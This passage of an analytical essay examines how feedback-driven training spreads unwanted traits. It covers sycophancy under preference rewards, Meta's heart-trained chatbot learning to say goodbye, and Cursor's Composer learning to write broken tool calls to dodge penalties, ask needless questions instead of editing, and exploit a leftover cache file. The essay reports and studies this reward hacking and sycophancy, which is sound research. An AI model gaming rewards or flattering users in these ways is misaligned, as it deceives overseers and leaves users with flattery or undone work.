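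If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there are unlimited data, B equals the difference in average reward between agreement and correction. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every such pair, agreement earns more reward by the log-odds of that preference, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that starts at 20% agreement reaches 27% after one round and 56% after four, so a mild preference among raters can produce a model that endorses the mistake more often than not.

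Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so its average reward is lower. But average reward predicts only the effect of very weak optimization. In this example, one full round of retraining removes most of the bad replies and still raises agreement from 20% to 25%.

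Real reward models don't fit raters' choices perfectly. For that case, Theorem 5 guarantees that the difference in average reward is at least

B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities for these pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the correction term is 0.22, and a B of 0.405 still guarantees that the reward favours agreement. With an average error of 4 points, the guarantee disappears.

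B can be positive both for users who believe something and for users who believe the opposite. This bias is therefore not a political or factual leaning of the raters, and balancing the opinions in the training data wouldn't remove it.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user. The paper cites a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after adjusting for truthfulness. Raters may also share the user's mistake, which leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT users do rate replies to their own prompts when they click thumbs up or down.

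Raters are not the only possible source of sycophancy, as the wrong-hint experiment showed with a reward for correctness alone.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval to test whether real reward models have this bias. SycophancyEval adds users' doubts and wrong guesses to standard factual tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

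For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user had a higher average score than replies that corrected the user. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

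So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Whether training increases sycophancy overall also depends on how large the reward differences are and how undecided the model is on each prompt.

The team next tested whether the scores predicted the effect of selection. They divided the prompts by whether the agreeing reply had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though this is a single comparison.

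The same reward model made both the prediction and the selection, so a match was likely, but the match still shows that the bias isn't limited to one model's wording. A more serious problem is that the instruction to support users probably also made the replies warmer and less hedged. The team did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have partly rewarded style. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

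### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

Like Soubki and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any output with the unwanted trait, in this case a reply that endorses a false belief. They also give a formula for its size:

λ = max(0, (1/t) ln(m₁/m₀))

The penalty divides m₁ by e^(t·λ), making it equal to m₀. Agreement and correction then have the same average weight, so the share of agreement does not change. Among all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalized model is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced. If ordinary training would already reduce sycophancy, the penalty is zero.

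For the raters with a 60% preference, λ is 0.405 however strong the optimization is. In the example with charming replies, no penalty is needed for one round, but after four rounds λ has to be 0.43. A developer who set the penalty from an early test would therefore set it too low.

Even with the penalty, a model that starts out endorsing 20% of false beliefs still endorses 20% of them afterwards. Charming replies also still become more common relative to clumsy ones, because the penalty reduces the reward for both by the same amount, so the remaining agreement becomes more persuasive. When training is repeated, each new model is the starting point for the next, so any increase that the penalty fails to prevent in one generation becomes part of the baseline that the next penalty leaves in place.

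Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts. This penalty holds only average sycophancy steady, so sycophancy can rise on some topics while it falls on others. Both versions need a reliable way to detect when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. A polite reply that never mentions the mistake is hard to classify, and training may teach the model to give agreeing replies that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

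OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o at the time scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common from the main model than from GPT-4o among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI did not say whether the grader in these tests was different from the one in training. If it was the same, the model may partly have learned forms of sycophancy that the grader does not detect.

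Reducing agreement can also have side effects, as selective breeding can. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved support. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but they also failed more often to support users who deserved it. The rate of such failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study used an instruction rather than a training penalty, but a penalty based on a crude detector of agreement could have the same effect.

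### Do people choose flattering answers?

The theory needs raters who prefer agreement. Several experiments have tested whether users do, and the answer depends on what they compare it with.

People tend to prefer an AI that takes their side to one that is neutral or critical. In two studies, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled AIs and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. All three had the same instructions about tone, so friendliness is less likely to explain the preference. People who chose the sycophantic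 AI tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model in policy discussions with 200 people. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. People did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone. In a separate test with a simulated user who kept insisting on wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version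 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users slightly disliked extra sycophancy. In their experiment, 1,500 people discussed economic decisions with a chatbot. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported what the user was already inclined to do. An instruction to make users feel confident in their inclination raised this share to 77%. Users rated the chatbot with this instruction 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

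These results would all make sense if approval rises with agreeableness up to a point and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near that point. With such a peak or plateau, users' ratings would make a blunt model more agreeable, but the covariance between agreement and approval would shrink to zero as the model approached the level users prefer. Shapira and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no agreement has no such stopping point, because a reply either endorses a belief or doesn't. This account of the results is tentative because the experiments used different models and topics, and people may want more agreement about their relationships than about their savings.

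After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it is unclear how much this would help. Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other AI users did, and they felt increasingly understood. Yet they were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Ratings of the chatbot would have missed this difference, even at the end of the study. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, however, people's liking for warm versions faded within four weeks.

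### Are newer models less sycophantic?

GPT-5's scores show that a developer can reduce sycophancy by its own measure. But when Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026, every model on average gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. They found no significant trend after 2024.

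In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more sycophantic. Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. Sycophancy fell again in generation 3.0. Across all test conditions, the least sycophantic 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as the 1.43 of the least sycophantic 2.0 model. That 3.0 model also scored the replies. Keough checked its scores against those of a more lenient model from another company and those of five human raters, including Keough and three relatives.

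Anthropic's automated audit for unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology showed a small improvement between two recent Claude models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) quotes average scores of 1.77 for Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. In the long conversations of *FIGS*, which were designed to provoke sycophancy, the eight recent models failed between 26% and 64% of the time.

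A model that stops gushing but still gives three arguments for the user's plan and one against it would improve in Anthropic's audit but not in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison. The trend in one-sided arguments may be flat because users no longer reward additional agreement, or because they still reward it but developers' penalties offset the gain. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need users' ratings of more and less agreeable replies to the same prompt, which companies have but rarely publish.

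## Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions

Researchers at Meta published how much weight they gave to the hearts that users can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. OpenAI did not do this for its thumbs ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of one chatbot that differed only in how much hearts counted, and tested all three on the public.

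### Training for hearts

Users put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Meta's team preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts best predicted whether people would come back. When the share of messages with hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot may simply be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

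The team trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, each a message with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Hearts are rare, so the team oversampled messages with hearts to make up 10% of the examples, or 100,000. At the usual rate, collecting that many would take about 100 million messages. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

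The chatbot was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. For each prompt it wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward, subject to a drift penalty. The reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

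| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

These gains mean about 1,100 hearts per million messages for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one, instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Both intervals are calculated as if every message were independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

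Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 16% for the aggressive version and 4% for the other. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the 16% drop means the helpfulness model would favour the baseline's reply over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

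Replies were only 1% longer in the moderate version and 2% shorter in the aggressive one. Because training often exaggerates a slight preference for long or short replies, the team had made sure that the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), but it took no similar precaution against goodbyes.

### Two rounds of picking

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. If developers picked messages in proportion to their hearts, these messages would have a fitness of 2 and make up 1.44% of the picked set instead of 0.72%, a selection effect of +0.72 percentage points. If training copied the picked messages faithfully, a second round would double the share again, to 2.88%. If people kept the same preference for goodbyes over other messages, about half of all messages would contain "bye" after seven rounds.

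Meta trained differently, so the agreement with the aggressive version's 2.8% proves nothing. The team made on the order of 10,000 small updates using a reward model's predictions, and it balanced heart reactions against other rewards and a drift penalty.

Even the factor of two depends on how the team counted. If it used the oversampled data, "bye" must have been 2.25 times as common in messages with hearts as in those without, because 2.25/(0.1 × 2.25 + 0.9) = 2. In ordinary traffic, where hearts are rare, the fitness of these messages would be about 2.25, and two rounds of picking would give 3.6%.

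### Why the chatbot said goodbye

People often send a heart when a conversation has gone well and is ending. The heart may be thanks for the whole conversation, but it is attached to the last message, which often contains a goodbye. The end of the conversation therefore causes both the heart and the "bye", playing the same role as the topic in the example about poems and plumbing. A model that learned to say goodbye only when users were leaving would not say it more often than before.

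The reward model could have learned this, since its input included the earlier conversation, but it only partly did. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day than to one that asked how the user was. When training compares four replies to the same greeting, scores like these favour the goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

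Han and colleagues had tested whether a reward model trained on separately rated messages could rank replies to the same prompt. Its accuracy was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on pairs. But they built the test from existing pairs by keeping one reply from each at random, so whether a reply was labeled good or bad was unrelated to the prompt. Hearts depend heavily on the conversation, so the test left out the problem that later caused the goodbyes.

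*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, reports the same problem with thumbs ratings. It describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. They also tended to rate the final answer rather than the chatbot's early clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict the ratings scored long answers higher than questions. A similar effect may explain why Meta AI asked fewer follow-up questions.

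Ending conversations early could also raise the heart rate without pleasing anyone more, because the team counted hearts per prompt. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and the average conversation has ten replies. The rate is then 0.1%. If early goodbyes shorten the average conversation to eight replies, the rate rises by 25% to 0.125%, even though no more people are satisfied than before. Han and colleagues did not publish conversation lengths or the share of users who returned for each version, so it is unclear how much of the 28% came from shorter conversations.

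### One message in a thousand

Hearts were most common in conversations about emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. After training, they increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who asks for a fact, reads the answer and leaves may be just as satisfied as someone who gives a heart, but the answer is recorded in the training data as one that got no heart.

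*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reaction as the product of whether the user likes the response and whether the user acts on that. Suppose people like 60% of both ordinary messages and goodbyes, but put a heart on one in 600 of the ordinary messages they like and one in 300 of the goodbyes they like. Ordinary messages then get hearts 0.1% of the time and goodbyes 0.2%. A reward model trained on hearts would score goodbyes higher even though people like them no better.

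Feedback is sparse elsewhere too. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers using a coding assistant inside Google, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. An automatic classification of what the developers typed next found negative reactions in about 7% of turns and positive ones in 1%. A heart can record only approval, so a system that relies on it misses most of this criticism.

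Feedback from the few users who give it can badly misrepresent the quality of a model's responses. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive although an estimated 83% of responses were good. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. Heart reactions probably skew in the opposite direction, since people who dislike a message have no reason to leave one.

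Both papers propose statistical corrections, but a record of reactions alone cannot show whether people liked a message less or were just less inclined to react. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how likely people are to like a message and how likely they are to react to it, and it removes the bias only if those estimates are right. Morandi and Viswanathan give their model rough figures for how often positive ratings arrive and how far negative ones outnumber them. In simulations, this brought the model's estimates within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while versions without that information were off by 22 to 33 points. Neither paper tested its correction on real users' reactions. Asking a random sample of users, including those who never react, what they thought of a message would be a more direct check.

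The users who give feedback can also change from one generation to the next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. It notes that as models improve, fewer people may complain about basic failures, so personal and emotional conversations could make up a larger share of the ratings even if they don't become more common. A company that retrained on such ratings would gradually be using feedback from different users.

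### Refusals and factual errors

Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model gave some proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the reward model's training data, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward. The two versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules slightly more often than the baseline. Tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further, and Han and colleagues report no margin of error, so part of the difference may be noise.

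People sent hearts for factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. More hearts would not necessarily fix this, because a user who doesn't notice an error has no reason to withhold a heart. Nam and colleagues make the same point about programmers who are satisfied with code that is subtly wrong.

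Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words in ways that went against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. People can therefore penalize a harmful answer once they recognize the harm, but users who send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation usually do so before they could recognize it.

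### Rewarding hearts only when a reply is helpful

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only for replies with a high helpfulness score. They did not test this, but it addresses a weakness in their training. They used separate sets of prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so on a prompt from the hearts set, only the drift penalty counted against an unhelpful goodbye. Under the proposed rule, a goodbye in reply to a greeting would score too low on helpfulness for its predicted hearts to count.

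Selection would continue among the replies that pass the rule. A good answer that ends with "Bye, sending love!" might still beat an equally good answer that ends with a question. A proper refusal could fail the helpfulness test, so the rule would need a separate condition for safety. False answers would pass whenever the helpfulness model failed to detect the error.

Setting the threshold would also be difficult. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, whatever the quality of the reply, so a fixed threshold would be stricter in long conversations. A better rule would require each reply to score at least as high as the baseline model's reply to the same prompt.

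Nie and colleagues were more cautious. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs and other reactions, but judged the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. They used only two of the predictions, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user continues the conversation, to help rank candidate replies for supervised finetuning. This ranking limits the damage from a bias in the thumbs prediction, because the bias can affect only the choice among replies the models have already written. The bias can still build up over many versions.

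Annotators' comparisons did not prevent every failure either. On users' prompts, a reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 71% of the time, but in the live test one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Hiding a trait from the reward model may not be enough to control the trait. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before scoring it, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns. Emojis may also have become more common because they accompany cheerful wording, which the reward model could still score. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

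Another approach is to predict many reactions instead of one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for Ash, a mental health chatbot. Its model predicts 39 signals, such as whether the user will agree, complain, report an insight or come back. In conversations with simulated users, picking replies only for predicted agreement raised the predicted return rate almost as much as picking for a weighted mix of 26 signals. But it also led the simulated users to write shorter messages and mention less distress, which the team interprets as people disclosing less. Picking for the mix left signs of distress almost unchanged.

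Training on selected replies did not always reproduce the effect of selecting them. When the team used the mix to pick the best of eight replies at each turn, simulated users agreed with the chatbot about 1 percentage point more often than when the team picked at random. After preference optimization towards high-scoring replies, the simulated users agreed about 4 points less often, even though the mix gave agreement a positive weight. A helpfulness condition could fail in the same way, so developers would have to test the trained model as well as the replies that pass the filter.

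Zhu and colleagues tested a trained model on real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group. The share who returned on the seventh day was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the existing model. Real users also agreed with the chatbot more often, the opposite of the result in the simulations. The deployed chatbot was built on a different model from the one in the simulations, so it is unclear whether the simulated users were misleading or the two models responded differently to training.

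## Cursor's coding models retrained on what programmers keep

Programmers implicitly rate an AI coding assistant's code by keeping or changing it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, turns this behaviour into rewards for two of its own models. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. The results for both are the company's own figures.

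### When autocomplete should stay silent

Tab came first. It runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Sometimes nothing in the code reveals what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is a distraction. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward that teaches the model when to show nothing. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

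0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing no suggestion therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected could explain nearly all of that increase, even if the remaining suggestions were no better. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. If the new model withheld 21 that they would have rejected and changed nothing else, they would accept 30 out of 79, or 38%, which is a 27% higher rate.

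If the new model had as many chances to make suggestions as the old one, the number accepted changed by a factor of 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. So programmers got about as much useful code as before, with fewer interruptions. Some suggestions may also have improved, since no model can withhold only the ones that people would reject. Cursor could check this by comparing acceptance rates at moments when both models would have suggested something.

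### A new Composer every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor serves the current version to programmers and records how they respond. It converts billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards, uses them to adjust the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can produce several generations a day.

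Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. The live loop avoids that problem by using real programmers. The loop has to be fast because the training method works best on outputs from the model it is updating. Training on older outputs is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two ways Cursor judges its agent's work in live tests. The first is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains after a fixed time. For the second, a language model reads the programmer's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as a request for the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error report.

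In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the loop increased the persistence of edits by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut waiting time by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the starting rates, the number of users or margins of error. If the training rewards use the same signals as the test, the test would not detect problems that those signals miss. This happened at OpenAI when it used thumbs ratings for both training and testing.

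Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tests are meant to catch significant regressions, so small losses could add up. If Cursor compared each version only with the previous one, and each scored 0.1 points lower, the score could fall by about 14 points over the 144 versions in a month. Comparing every version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

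### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick, but selection can produce it even if Composer plans nothing. Suppose that on a hard task, 16% of Composer's replies succeed, 64% fail without a broken call, and 20% contain a broken call. Training multiplies the weight of a success by 1.5 and of a failure by 0.5. It discards replies with a broken call, so their weight doesn't change. Fitness here means the change in a reply's probability.

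| Reply | Share now | Fitness if Cursor drops broken calls | Fitness if broken calls count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 16% | 1.97 | 2.27 |
| Honest failure | 64% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Broken call | 20% | 1.32 | 0.76 |

If Cursor drops the broken calls, they have twice the fitness of honest failures. Their fitness is also higher than the average for all honest attempts, which is 0.92 because most honest attempts fail, so broken calls rise from 20% to 26% of replies. If Cursor instead counts broken calls as failures, the average fitness of honest attempts is 1.06 and broken calls fall to 15% of replies.

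On an easy task, discarding broken calls does not make them spread. If 90% of honest attempts succeed, their average weight is 1.4, which is more than a discarded reply gets. In this example, discarding favours broken calls only where honest attempts fail more than half the time, which fits the pattern Cursor saw. If Composer can learn to solve the hard task, successful attempts eventually replace the broken calls. But if only a fifth of its honest attempts ever succeed, broken calls make up half of its replies after four rounds.

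Leaving an output out of the data gives it a fitness of zero in supervised finetuning. In reinforcement learning, the output instead gets neither reward nor penalty, which is an advantage when it would usually have been penalized. The omission also hides why broken calls spread, because someone who measured selection only on the filtered data would find no broken calls there and would attribute their spread to training.

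Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Developers face a similar choice with runs that exceed a length limit, and some leave them out. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says one earlier study found that leaving them out made outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if the longest runs escaped a penalty. Other studies had mixed results. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out overlong runs in small trials and kept them in.

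Counting errors works less well on long tasks because, as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out, one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. To train Composer 2.5, the team inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to respond the same way without the hint.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It could lose reward for a bad edit but not for asking a clarifying question, which contained no code to judge. Composer learned to ask these questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, but did not publish the new formula. Cursor says editing would have fallen steeply without the change.

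Asking a question had the same advantage that Cursor deliberately gave to staying silent in Tab. If a kept edit scores 1 and an undone edit scores -1, asking a question, which scores 0, is better on average whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. Silence from an autocomplete model does little harm because the programmer just keeps typing, but an agent that asks a needless question leaves the work undone.

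Cursor can't treat every question as a failure, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. One compromise would be a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.2, editing scores better than asking when the edit has more than a 40% chance of surviving. Too large a penalty would encourage hasty edits. For Composer 2, Cursor tests both how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when it should only answer a question.

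This failure also makes the 2.28% gain harder to interpret. If Composer had only avoided the 2.2% of its edits that programmers were certain to undo, the share that persisted would have risen by about that much even if no edit got better. The drop in dissatisfied messages is some evidence of a real improvement, but a programmer who answers a needless question may not express dissatisfaction. The share of all requests that lead to a lasting edit would be a better measure, because needless questions would lower it.

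### What programmers notice within an hour

Jackson and colleagues accept that a live loop gives a model more opportunities to exploit flaws in the reward, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score. People trying to get work done are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, Jackson and colleagues write, raising it makes the model better by definition.

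Cursor's later experience supports the claim about simulations. In one exercise, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features deleted from a program. It worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor discovered such workarounds with monitoring tools.

Users' judgement restrains a model only if it affects the reward. While working with real users, Composer learned to break tool calls and to avoid edits by asking questions. Programmers could see that a task had failed or that a question was unnecessary, but Cursor discarded the evidence of the failures and attached no penalty to the questions. Feedback from real users also taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye as an easy way to get heart reactions.

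Some faults also appear too late to affect the feedback, which Composer gets within an hour of suggesting an edit. By then a programmer has often noticed if the code fails to compile, crashes or does the wrong thing. But a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and badly organized code slows people down only when they have to change it. Until then, edits with either fault can count as kept. Programmers may also keep a mediocre edit because fixing it would take longer than putting up with it.

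*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for slower effects of this kind by comparing 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The analysis suggests that these problems then slowed further work.

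Some of the warnings may be false alarms. The study also doesn't test Composer's loop, because programmers at the time were choosing among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it does show that problems can build up in code over months even when the first weeks look very productive.

A fast loop can spread such a fault widely before anyone finds it. Suppose programmers keep 90% of hasty edits through the first hour and 88% of careful ones, and 10% of edits are hasty at the start. If each generation exactly reproduced the mix of edits kept from the previous one, 74% of edits would be hasty after a month of retraining every five hours. Real updates probably change the model much less, but hasty edits would still become more common.

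Waiting longer before giving the reward would catch more faults, but it conflicts with the need for fresh data. When a fault appears after a month, the model that wrote the code may be more than 100 versions old. Developers could also look early for faults that usually take time to appear. Cursor rewards coding style in Composer 2's simulated training and tests the quality of the model's code. It also sells tools for problems that programmers miss. In *Bots for the last mile*, Lalkaka introduces one that watches for regressions as a change goes into use and another that finds and fixes security holes. Developers could turn these tools' findings into rewards, but a model can exploit an automatic check too. For example, Jackson and colleagues mention splitting code into needlessly small functions to get a better complexity score.

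### Later models

Cursor does not appear to have published further results from the five-hour loop. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5, but in its report Cursor credits additional pretraining and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Outside tests of Composer 2.5 don't isolate the loop's effect either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 took an average of 6.7 minutes per task in tests by the research company Artificial Analysis, but task time doesn't measure whether the code lasts.

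SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Newer models are still trained on programmers' sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between developers and agents, but does not specify whether edits that programmers kept were given more weight. It also discloses that an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code was accidentally included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

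Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. In a live loop, longer tasks would produce fewer rewards, but each would reflect a finished piece of work. More bugs would surface before the reward, though a security hole could still go unnoticed for months.
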